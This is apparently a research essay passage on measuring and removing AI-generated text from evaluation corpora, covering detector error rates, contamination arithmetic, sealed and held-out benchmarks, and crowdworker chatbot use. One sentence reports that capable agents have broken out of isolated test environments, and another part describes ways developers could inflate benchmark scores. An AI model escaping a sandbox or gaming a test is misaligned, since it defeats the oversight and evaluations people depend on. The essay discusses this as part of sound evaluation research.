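| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0% | 98.9% | 83.3% | 0.10% |
| ProseLens | 99.9% | 93.9% | 45.7% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.8% | 93.4% | 62.5% | 2.15% |

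The last column covers 9,687 English documents that the researchers were confident people had written. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Pangram's true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

Bradley Emi, a co-author, works at Pangram Labs, which also gave the team credits for its service. The main result isn't especially favorable to the company, since general-purpose models matched its product. Still, evaluators should give more weight to tests by outsiders where they exist. Jabarian and Imas declare no financial ties, and they found that an earlier Pangram model performed at least as well.

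These detectors do worst on machine prose that expresses human ideas, where even the best missed about a sixth and Gemini 4 Carbon nearly a fifth. Some of those misses hardly count as errors, because the researchers classed any human text that had passed through a model as machine prose, and the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold, so the researchers didn't score it on this category. The miss rate would be lower if human text counted as machine prose only after substantial rewriting, but the test doesn't show by how much.

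In 2026, Epoch AI found that detectors also miss more generated text when the model imitates a real author. It gave three models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram 3.3.2 missed 10% of the 297 imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, with Pangram missing 25% overall and 48% of the pieces by Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the same models got only a short, plain prompt, the three detectors together made three misses in 891 attempts. Most people who fill websites with generated text probably don't ask for imitations, but those who do will evade detection more often.

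### Why the miss rate decides what is left

A teacher who checks essays has good reason to fear false positives, because each one may be a false accusation. For someone filtering a corpus, a false positive usually costs one discarded document, whereas a miss puts generated text into the corpus. If a share *p* of the incoming text is generated, the miss rate is *m* and the false-positive rate is *f*, then

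residual contamination = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.1% of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026 are generated. At that rate, about 3,100 of every 10,000 documents of equal length would be generated. A detector that misses 3% of them and removes almost no human documents would leave 93 generated documents in a filtered corpus of about 6,993, or about 1.3%. If it missed 20% instead, 620 of about 7,520 documents would be generated, or about 8%.

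| Miss rate | Where the rate comes from | Generated documents left | Residual contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34% | Pangram's own figure for Pangram 4 | 11 | 0.15% |
| 1.1% | GPT-6.1 Sol, fully generated text | 34 | 0.5% |
| 3% | Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, fully generated text | 93 | 1.3% |
| 10% | Pangram 3.3.2, imitations of real authors | 310 | 4.3% |
| 20% | Roughly Gemini 4 Carbon, machine prose on human ideas | 620 | 8.2% |

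The first row uses Pangram's own benchmarks, in which Pangram 4 caught 99.66% of generated text, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 missed generated text about ten times as often, so a buyer who relied on the advertised rate could underestimate tenfold how much generated text remains.

Generated documents on the real web include both fully generated text and machine prose expressing human ideas. If they were split evenly between the two, the miss rate would be about 11.5% and the residual contamination about 5%. The split is the least certain input to the calculation because nobody knows the true proportions.

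False positives barely affect the result. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter would throw away 69 of the 6,900 human documents, and the residual contamination would still be 1.3%. Most detectors give a score, and evaluators can therefore make them stricter by lowering the threshold above which a text counts as generated. At the default threshold, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 93.0% of all machine prose in the test, whether the ideas were human or not. With false positives of up to 1% allowed on trusted English texts, it caught 96.1%, which cuts the misses from 7.0% to 3.9%. Detectors also rank differently for this purpose. GPT-6.1 Sol has more false positives than Pangram 4.1 but only a third as many misses on fully generated text, so it would leave a cleaner corpus.

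For documents averaging 751 words, GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per thousand documents at standard prices, and Pangram 4.1 costs $376. At the lower price, checking a million-document reference corpus would cost $27,000, and checking billions of pages would cost tens of millions of dollars. A free model such as Open Pangram is more realistic for a developer with that much text.

The generated documents that pass the filter resemble human writing more closely than typical generated text does, so a 1.3% share of them probably does less harm in a comparison of style than the same share of ordinary chatbot output would. They do more harm when an evaluator uses the filtered corpus to measure another detector's false-positive rate. The same is true of a small amount of generated text in an archive from 2022.

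### Is reliable detection possible in principle?

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every detector, however clever. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of texts. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. The limit is

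AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. Even a detector that reached this limit would miss much of the generated text at a low false-positive rate, because the share it catches can't exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches at most 51%, and the corpus in the calculation above would still be about 18% generated after filtering. To catch 90% at that false-positive rate, TV must be at least 0.89.

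The theorem doesn't give the distance between human and machine text. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that this distance shrinks as models improve, since a better model imitates human text more closely. Their evidence came from small networks trained on artificial sequences and from four sizes of GPT-2, with the vocabulary reduced to five categories to make the distance possible to estimate. In both experiments, larger models were closer to the text they had learned from.

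Later results go against the prediction. By the second limit, a detector that catches 96.7% of generated documents with almost no false positives shows that TV is at least about 0.97 for the documents in that test. Models improved greatly between GPT-2 and 2026, yet detection became more accurate. One likely reason is that developers now train chatbots beyond imitating web text, to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer, and this produces a recognizable style. A developer could instead train a model to write like ordinary people, so the distance may yet shrink.

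Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) responded to the theorem with another in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They showed that if TV is above zero for a single sample, it approaches 1 as the detector gets more samples from the same source. Suppose 75% of generated passages and 25% of human passages have some feature, which makes TV 0.5 for one passage. A detector given 11 independent passages from the same source will be right 96.6% of the time if it classifies them by whether most have the feature. TV for the whole set is 0.93, and the limit on the AUROC rises from 0.875 to 0.998.

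The number of samples a detector needs grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance, so halving the distance means the detector needs about four times as many samples. Longer documents can help for the same reason, though Schnell points out that extra text can't hurt the best possible detector but may not help it.

Schnell also explains that the two theorems don't contradict each other, because one describes how hard a single observation is to classify and the other describes what more observations add. In practice, detection in a corpus therefore depends on how much text from one source the evaluator can judge together. Schnell and Govindan could pool 15 pages from a website because many sites are mostly human-written or mostly generated. An evaluator can't pool a 40-word forum comment with the next comment, which comes from someone else. Pooling also doesn't work for an article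 in which a person wrote some paragraphs and a model wrote the others.

### Who vouches for the human texts?

A false-positive rate is only as reliable as the evidence that people wrote the test texts, and most tests use the texts' dates as that evidence. Jabarian and Imas used human writing from before 2020. Epoch AI took its 495 human passages from arXiv and from copies that the Wayback Machine had archived before 2022, and neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of them. Detection therefore still depends on old text for calibration, even though it is meant to let evaluators use newer text.

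The tests show that detectors seldom flag text people wrote before ChatGPT. It is harder to establish whether this holds for text people write in 2026. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) argues that people are picking up habits from chatbots and that human and machine writing will become more alike. If so, false positives on new human text could rise, and tests on older text would not reveal the increase.

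Researchers who work with new text often compare detectors with each other instead. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-written and 500 that it had labeled human. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which only Pangram had labeled AI-written. Either GPTZero missed about a fifth of the generated articles, or about a fifth of Pangram's AI labels were wrong, or each detector made some of the errors. Pangram's record on old text makes the first explanation more likely, but only if journalists still write much as they did before 2020.

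Desai and colleagues had the same difficulty with 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model they tested. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram 4.1 labeled human, compared with 0.01% of the older English texts. The extra flags could be false positives, or Pangram could have missed some generated articles. The researchers could not verify who wrote the articles.

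The near-zero false positive rate also depends on which texts they trusted. They left out 2,002 of the 11,689 human documents, including everything not in English, because they suspected machine translation. They also distrusted some web pages that supposedly predated 2022 but had AI-written summaries appended. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged about 0.3% of the full set, so nearly all of its false positives were among the documents they removed. The exclusion seems reasonable, but it means the near-zero rate applies only to English text from trusted sources, which is cleaner than a fresh crawl.

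A general-purpose model can also rely on a date in the text instead of judging the prose. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was written before language models existed. When it used this argument on machine prose with human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. The effect on the overall results was small. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they repeated the test without changing the years. Someone who filters rewritten versions of old articles should still remove the dates first.

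The miss rate is easier to test on current material, because an evaluator can generate text whenever it is needed, while getting new human text of known origin requires someone to supervise the writing. But it is hard to guess how other people prompt their models. Geng and Poibeau complain that most benchmarks cover only simple, direct prompts, and that researchers don't agree on what counts as generated text.

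### Flawed benchmarks and unfamiliar models

Some benchmarks make generated text too easy to recognize. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, examined DetectRL, a popular benchmark. They searched its 56,000 entries for telltale phrases and found 20,325 potentially affected. Of the texts by Anthropic's Claude, 98.5% contained such a phrase, usually an opening like "Here is" followed by a description of the task. Other entries were refusals. In one setting, Google's PaLM declined 396 of 700 creative writing tasks, and the benchmark kept these responses as samples of machine writing.

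A classifier trained on these texts learns to recognize generated text by its opening phrase. Dingfelder and Riess found that the words of this phrase were among the strongest influences on the classifier's verdicts, and that putting such a phrase in front of a human text could help to fool it. If a benchmark's test set contains the same phrases, the reported miss rate will be too low for web pages whose owners have deleted the opening line. Epoch AI guarded against a similar problem by removing titles and headings. It also cut the last sentences of the other passages because some of the generated ones broke off mid-thought.

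Detection benchmarks can leak too. Most of the 24 datasets Desai and colleagues used are public, so the general-purpose models may have seen the documents in training. On 200 stories published or generated after the training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Leakage therefore can't explain much of the result, at least for stories.

New models are a more lasting problem. Geng and Poibeau cite a test in which Binoculars reached an AUROC of only 0.55 on text by Claude, barely better than chance, but at least 0.88 on text by several other models. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li tested Binoculars and six other detectors on unfamiliar models and kinds of text. The detectors performed poorly at a fixed false-positive rate, and even moderate efforts to evade them often succeeded.

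The newest detectors seem to do better, perhaps because models from the same developer write alike. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including two models released after it, but only 20% of texts by models from eight other companies. Identifying the company is harder than recognizing machine writing, so it might still recognize the other texts as machine-written. But the gap suggests that detectors have mostly been exposed to text from a few large developers' models.

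An evaluator can estimate the detector's miss rate before filtering by having the latest models write a few hundred texts like those the corpus will contain and counting how many the detector misses. The estimate is still imprecise. Nine misses in 300 texts would mean a miss rate of 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 5.6%, which corresponds to residual contamination between 0.6% and 2.5%.

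### Human writing that a filter may remove

An average false-positive rate can hide a high rate for one kind of writing. Pangram warns that its version 3.3 is more likely to flag lists, instructions, technical manuals, tables of contents, reference sections, templated text and dense equations. When it introduced that version, Pangram also reported slightly more false positives on human text that had gone through Google Translate. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that AI translations and reference sections are also outside the intended scope of Pangram 4.1. It adds that the percentages it reports are the detector's outputs, not established proportions of generated text.

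Suppose manuals make up 1% of the human text in a crawl, and a detector flags 10% of them but no other human text. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.1%. That is excellent for a general corpus, because removing 0.1% of the human documents can't change the share of documents with any given feature by more than about 0.1 percentage points. But an evaluator who wants a corpus of manuals would lose the tenth of them that look most like machine writing.

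Generated text left in the human sample makes a model look closer to human writing than it is. A filter that removes the most formulaic human texts has the opposite effect, because the remaining texts make people look less formulaic than they are. The two errors can cancel out, but an evaluator has no reason to expect them to.

In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of training classifiers makes such losses likely. Machine text clusters together, whereas human writing is so varied that no training set covers it. They prove that a classifier can be almost perfect on its training data and still do much worse on human writing in general. They instead train a detector to learn only what machine text looks like and treat everything else as human. On one dataset, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.983 and, when set to catch 95% of the generated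 texts, flagged 8.9% of the human ones.

That false-positive rate is far above those of the best detectors in 2026. The approach could also count text from a new model with an unfamiliar style as "everything else" and pass it as human. Zeng and colleagues report good results on models that their detector had not seen, but in corpus cleaning, missing generated text does more harm than wrongly flagging human text.

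Learners of English, the group that the detectors of 2023 treated worst, seem to fare much better now. Desai and colleagues' corpus includes 657 essays by learners, and Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the English documents that the researchers trusted. In a study that Schnell describes, Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for Graduate Record Examination essays and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. An evaluator working with writers or genres that these tests don't cover can run the detector on old texts of the same kind and see which ones it flags.

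## The case for sealed tests and newly written text

Archive dates and detectors help an evaluator judge text that is already published. An evaluator can instead use unpublished text, or watch someone write new text. A crawler can't collect a file that isn't on the web, so even next year's models won't have learned it from there. If a person writes a passage in front of a witness, the author is known, even if the prose reads like a chatbot's. An evaluator who commissions text under observation and keeps it private gets writing that is human, current and unseen, which neither an archive nor a detector can guarantee.

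This works only as long as certain people keep their promises. Who they are depends on the kind of test.

### Tests held by a custodian

In a typical held-out test, a custodian keeps the items, runs each model on them and publishes only the scores. A current example is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the set has 338 problems, 12 of them public. A model may reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns the answer.

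Users of the scores have to trust Epoch AI both to guard the problems and to get them right, because few outsiders can check them for mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the 350 it had at the time. Some of these errors may date from the benchmark's announcement in November 2024.

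Users also have to trust the developers under test. A custodian can't run a closed model on its own machines, so it sends the problems to the developer's servers through an API, a connection that lets outside programs use the model. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that this can expose the test, and that developers often can't hand over the model instead. They describe a system called TRUCE that can bring the model and the test together in a secure computing environment. The test also has to stay sealed while it is running, and capable agents (models that act on their own with software tools) have broken out of test environments meant to isolate them.

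A held-out test stops being useful when its items get out, or when the best models solve nearly all of them.

### Who could see FrontierMath

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath caused a dispute in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI can see the problems and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know the details. Most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In a reply in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI wrote that it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material.

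Access alone doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. But outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, and a developer can gain from a test without training on it, for instance by using it to choose between versions of a model. Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called for a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, and objected that OpenAI would have the statements of all 50 held-out problems. His objection is reasonable because OpenAI, even without solutions to copy into a training set, could pay mathematicians to solve the problems or train a model on similar ones.

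Fifty problems are also too few to expose moderate memorization. Suppose a model solves about half of the 50 and half of the other 250. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/250) ≈ 7.7 percentage points

so a gap of less than about 15 points could easily be chance.

Repeated testing can inflate a score even if nobody sees the test items. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 50%, and announces only the best result on 50 problems. If luck affects each version independently, that result will average about 63%. A custodian can prevent this by limiting the number of runs or publishing every result.

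### Encrypted answers

Encryption lets an evaluator publish a file that only someone with the key can read. Like a hash, an encrypted file can also show later that nobody changed the answers. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own mathematical research with the answers encrypted. The test lost its value as soon as they released the solutions on February 13, 2026. Readers had to trust the mathematicians not to have shared the answers beforehand.

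Because the questions were public, it was also hard to know how much people had helped an AI system. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the first round as an informal experiment and the second as a formal benchmark. For the second, the organizers kept ten new problems private and tested four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university-built programs that call publicly available models. They declined offers to test companies' internal models, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

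Thirty mathematicians spent two days refereeing the proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 39 submissions, so refereeing each one took about a day and a half of an expert's time. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that the referees considered essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. This count combines results from all the systems, so it isn't any one system's success rate.

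Even these problems had passed through developers' servers before the test. Gilbert describes in *First Proof, Second Proof* how contributors prepared about 20 questions and the team tried them on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to see whether a model could already solve them or come close. The terms of use forbade the companies to keep the data. If the team dropped the problems that models could solve, the remaining ten are harder than typical research questions, and the scores understate what the models can do on such questions.

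A third round, in October 2026, gave each of five systems 24 hours to work on ten more problems. The organizers had changed the scoring as well as the problems, so nobody can pool the two rounds to get a larger sample. A score from ten problems is very rough, because a system that can solve half of all such problems will solve three or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time.

### Marker strings

Some evaluators publish a test and ask developers to leave it out of training. They put a long random string in every file, and cooperating developers discard any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 tasks, has such a string in its task files.

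The string can also show later whether a developer left the files out. It has more than 10³⁶ possible values, so a model that can complete it was almost certainly trained on text containing it. But that text may have been an article about the string rather than the test.

Marker strings work only if every developer filters for them, and they fail when someone copies a question without the string. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets. The strings take almost no effort to add, so there is little reason to leave them out, but they are the weakest protection discussed here.

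### Text newer than the model

A test can also consist of public text published after a model's training cutoff. Nobody has to keep this text secret, but the evaluator has to trust the developer's stated cutoff. That date usually covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and developers may use newer material in later stages.

Desai and colleagues therefore consider text completely safe only if it dates from after a model's release. To study whether models can identify who wrote a text, they collected 3,143 peer reviews, papers, stories and Reddit comments from after September 22, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. All of these are new to that model, but 28% predate the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 came out about ten days after they finished collecting, so for that model they had to rely on its stated cutoff of June 2026.

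Much of this new text was AI-generated. Pangram 4.1 labeled 49% of the peer reviews (770 of 1,559) and a quarter of the 120 papers as AI-written, but very few of the stories and Reddit comments.

For some tests, it doesn't matter if the text is machine-written. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes arXivMath, which uses a language model to turn paper abstracts into questions. To test whether a model can do mathematics, an evaluator needs only the answers to be correct and unseen. The same paper presents OpenConjecture, which collects conjectures by human mathematicians.

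These tests are useful only for a short time, because developers soon train new models on the same text. An evaluator can keep replacing the items, but then a change in scores from one year to the next may come from the items rather than the models.

### A proposal for tests that models can't learn

In May 2026, Al-Lawati and colleagues proposed publishing tests in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. Their method relies on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer processes the whole question before it starts to answer. At each layer of the network, it calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in a "KV cache." It can then write the answer from this cache and the last token's state just before the final layer, without the words of the question. Ordinary training requires those words, because the model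 learns by predicting each token from the ones before it.

The evaluator would run the questions through a chosen "anchor" model and publish the resulting numbers, with the correct answers in plain text. Other models represent text with different numbers, so a tester would first translate the cache, using a mapping calculated from the two models' parameters. The proposal sets three conditions:

- Recovering the questions from the numbers must be impractical.
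- A model must answer about as it would if it had read the words.
- The numbers must be translatable to other models.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. Researchers have reconstructed text from KV caches, although their attacks work much less well on newer designs. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest protecting the cache by adding noise or disguising its numbers. A simpler attack also looks possible, in which someone loads the cache into the anchor model and adds an instruction to repeat the question. A developer might not even need the question's text, since it could keep the cache fixed and train a model to produce the published answers from it.

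The evidence for the other two conditions comes mostly from related work, such as joining the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. Outsiders couldn't read the questions, so they would have to trust the evaluator to have encoded good ones, or check the scores against the anchor model's. The method also doesn't suit long conversations or agent tasks, where later questions depend on earlier answers.

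Storage is less of an obstacle. One older model's cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes, but heavy compression reduces this to about 350 megabytes. The test would stop being useful once someone recovered the questions, so a custodian is the safer choice until researchers have tried attacks like these on a real example.

### The ICML 2020 reviews

The 15,136 peer reviews for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) are old and sealed. The 3,342 reviewers wrote them more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and the conference never published the reviews or named the reviewers. Hal Daumé III, one of the conference's program chairs, still had access to them and co-authored the study by Desai and colleagues.

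Each model received one review at a time and had no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. A random guess among the actual reviewers would be right about once in 3,300 tries.

The models could not have memorized who wrote the reviews, but they had learned from the reviewers' other writing. The researchers asked Fable 5.2 to rate how well it knew each person from 0 to 3. It identified the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0. Its correct answers tended to point to technical reasoning and references to earlier work. In a separate set of public reviews, it named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own papers and 17% of the others.

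No test item leaked here, so this is not benchmark leakage. But the reviews are not independent of the training data, which contains other work by the same people. This is acceptable in a test of author identification, where knowledge of authors is part of the ability under test, but it could be a flaw in other tests. For example, if an evaluator asks a model to predict from a review whether the conference accepted the paper, a model that recognizes the paper could answer from memory, because the accepted papers are public. An unpublished mathematics problem can have the same weakness if its solution uses a method from the author's earlier papers.

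Choosing little-known writers reduces this dependence, and an evaluator can ask the model in advance how familiar it is with them. Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it. But people who publish little may write differently from those who publish a lot, so the sample may be less representative.

The researchers also had to send private reviews to outside companies while exposing them as little as possible. Daumé ran all the experiments on the reviews, and no other author saw them. The companies received the text of each review but no names, email addresses or ID numbers, and the scoring took place locally. For DeepSeek's model, the researchers used only hosts that retain no data. For the other models, they used paid APIs whose terms forbid training on customers' inputs and outputs. They also avoided chat apps, which can give a model information about the account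 holder.

These precautions reduce the risk, but the reviews are less sealed than before. Outsiders can't verify that a company keeps to its terms, and a ban on training doesn't stop it from storing the reviews. Removing names also protects reviewers less than usual when the recipient's model can identify who wrote more than half of the texts.

### Paid writers and chatbots

Evaluators can also pay people to write new text. For TwiceTold, a recent dataset that Desai and colleagues used, people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas. Because the plots came from a model, the dataset is suitable for studying wording but a problem for studying storytelling.

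Anyone who uses commissioned text has to trust the writers. Many researchers hire them through crowd work platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which pay people for short tasks. A worker who uses a chatbot to write the text finishes sooner and earns more per hour.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, were among the first to measure this. They paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to condense a medical abstract to about 100 words. They had trained a classifier on summaries written before ChatGPT's release and on summaries by ChatGPT. It labeled 15 to 21 of the 46 new summaries as generated, depending on the threshold. Keystroke records showed no pasting in five summaries, and the classifier labeled all five as human. The sample was small, and chatbots do this task well.

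Later researchers used larger samples and other evidence. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific. Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy and recorded when people pasted text or switched tabs. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* checks whether participants' keystrokes could have produced their finished answers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026) matched 408 Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories with the studies they had completed.

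| Study | Platform and date of data | Sample | Estimated chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, first study | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | 46 summaries | 33% to 46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, follow-up | Prolific, July 2023 | 168 summaries | 33% to 35% of summaries |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, May to July 2025 | 928 people in three studies | About 9% of people (includes other outsourcing) |
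| Xu and Malkin | Both, July to August 2025 | 250 people | Under 10% of people on Prolific, over 80% on Mechanical Turk |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | 712,930 submissions | 1% of submissions |

The lowest figure covers every kind of study, including many that require no writing. Of the submissions that involved ChatGPT, 57.5% included free-form answers. If one in ten of all submissions required such answers, workers would have used ChatGPT in about 6% of those, which is close to the two Prolific figures from 2025. Sehgal and colleagues also counted only ChatGPT, although about three-quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month.

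Asking writers whether they used a chatbot isn't a reliable check. In the 2023 follow-up, only 11 of 31 workers with clear signs of chatbot use admitted it. Sehgal and colleagues found that 68% of the workers whose histories they examined had used ChatGPT on at least one study. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly, but only 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. If the weekly users were as likely to have done so as the workers whose histories were examined, the share across the whole survey would be at least 43%.

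Researchers often fail to notice, too. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Only 44 of the 100 had seen signs of language models in their data, and experienced researchers were more likely to have seen them. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers without any special treatment. (Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.)

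Fully automated answers seem rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which they were rare at most survey providers, but software flagged about 16% of 400 responses from one company. Prolific funded the study and developed the software.

### Requests, keystroke records and supervision

The 2023 follow-up also tested ways to discourage chatbot use among 720 workers, split into nine groups. With no measures in place, the classifier estimated chatbot use at 27.6%. The estimate fell to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Blocking copy and paste instead gave almost the same result. A vaguer request to use "your own words" had little effect.

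These measures have side effects. People asked not to use a model wrote summaries with fewer of the abstract's key terms, even when the classifier judged the summaries human. Blocking paste removes one of the best signs of chatbot use, and Xu and Malkin found that blocking paste also lowered the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, they found no chatbot use among 50 people asked to avoid AI. But fewer than five of the 50 in the comparison group had used a chatbot, so part of the difference may be chance.

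Keystroke records are good evidence that a worker pasted an answer but weaker evidence that the worker composed it, because a worker can read a chatbot's answer from a phone and type it in.

Payment rules don't discourage chatbot use much. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions where workers had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions and researchers had decided whether to pay. The researchers paid for all 60. But 5% of workers were responsible for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate would have been 0.4% instead of 1%. An evaluator who works with the same writers over many tasks therefore has a better chance of finding the ones to avoid.

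A supervisor in the room can do more, such as ban phones and watch the screen. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates studies with supervision or identity checks as lower risk, though few studies have directly measured how much supervision helps. People may also write differently when observed. In an in-person trial with 88 students, Xu and Malkin didn't see some habits common among online participants, such as browsing other websites during a survey. Supervised sessions are also too short for most writers to finish a novel or a long technical report.

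Cost limits the size of a commissioned corpus. At the 2023 rate of a dollar per 100 words, a million words would cost $10,000, not including supervision. That is an affordable price for a few thousand short texts, but a sample of that size is too small to measure rare phrases reliably.

An evaluator can also run a detector on commissioned text. If 9% of the texts are generated and the detector misses 3% of those, about 0.3% of the filtered corpus is generated, compared with 1.3% for the web text in the earlier calculation. If the writers mostly had a chatbot rewrite their own ideas and the detector missed 20% of the results, that share would be about 1.9%.

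## The case for measuring contamination and correcting for it

Nobody can prove that a large corpus of recent writing contains no generated text. Detectors miss some of it, and some paid writers use chatbots even when asked not to. But an evaluator can work without a pure corpus by estimating the generated share, reporting it with a margin of error, and subtracting its effect from the results. Ancient-DNA researchers have made similar corrections for samples with up to 65% contamination.

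Any test of purity also has a mathematical limit. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, model a text as a series of words chosen by a language model, a share of which an editor replaces. These edits are the "contamination" in the title. If the share is large enough, the edited text can match some human writer's word probabilities exactly, and then no test can tell the two apart. If the model is never more than *R* times as likely as that writer to choose a given word in a given context, replacing a share 1 − 1/*R* of the words is enough, which is half of them when *R* = 2.

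Few people edit this skillfully, and a text with half its words replaced may hardly count as machine-written anyway. For lighter editing, Li and colleagues show that a reliable test exists if the texts are long enough. But building the test requires a full description of how people write, and nobody has one.

### Correcting a detector's count

The obvious way to estimate the generated share is to run a detector on a sample and adjust for its errors. If the detector flags a share *d* of the texts, with a false-positive rate *f* and a miss rate *m*, the generated share is

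*c* = (*d* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), a study of arXiv papers, uses this formula with a false-positive rate measured on papers from 2020 to 2022 and assumes a miss rate of zero. If a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% flags 22% of a corpus, the estimated share of generated text is 21.2% under that assumption, but 23.6% if the miss rate is 10%.

Text written before ChatGPT's release can show how often a detector mistakes human writing for AI writing, but not how often it misses AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for two detectors on admissions essays submitted before the release. The researchers couldn't estimate a miss rate, because they didn't know which later applicants had used AI.

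The formula also magnifies errors when the detector is weak. Visokay and colleagues used Binoculars only on English pages. In a benchmark of other languages, it caught only 15.1% of the generated texts, and dividing by 0.15 would multiply any error in the flagged share by more than six. They also did not count the commercial detector Pangram 4 as independent evidence, because its errors are closely tied to those of Open Pangram. The 95% interval for their August 2026 estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, includes uncertainty about the detectors' error rates, but it still depends on the generated texts in the benchmarks resembling those on the web.

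### Estimating the share from word frequencies

An evaluator can also estimate how much of a corpus is machine-generated without classifying individual documents. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) describes a method from 2024 that relies on words that models use unusually often. In peer reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a sentence was about 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and about ten times as likely to contain "commendable."

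Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences by people and in 21 of every 1,000 by a model. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in the corpus, the generated share is (3 − 1)/(21 − 1), or 10%. One word is unreliable because a new topic or fashion could also explain the rise, so the method combines all non-technical adjectives:

1. Collect reviews from before ChatGPT, and have a model write reviews from the same instructions.
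2. Count how many sentences in each collection contain each adjective.
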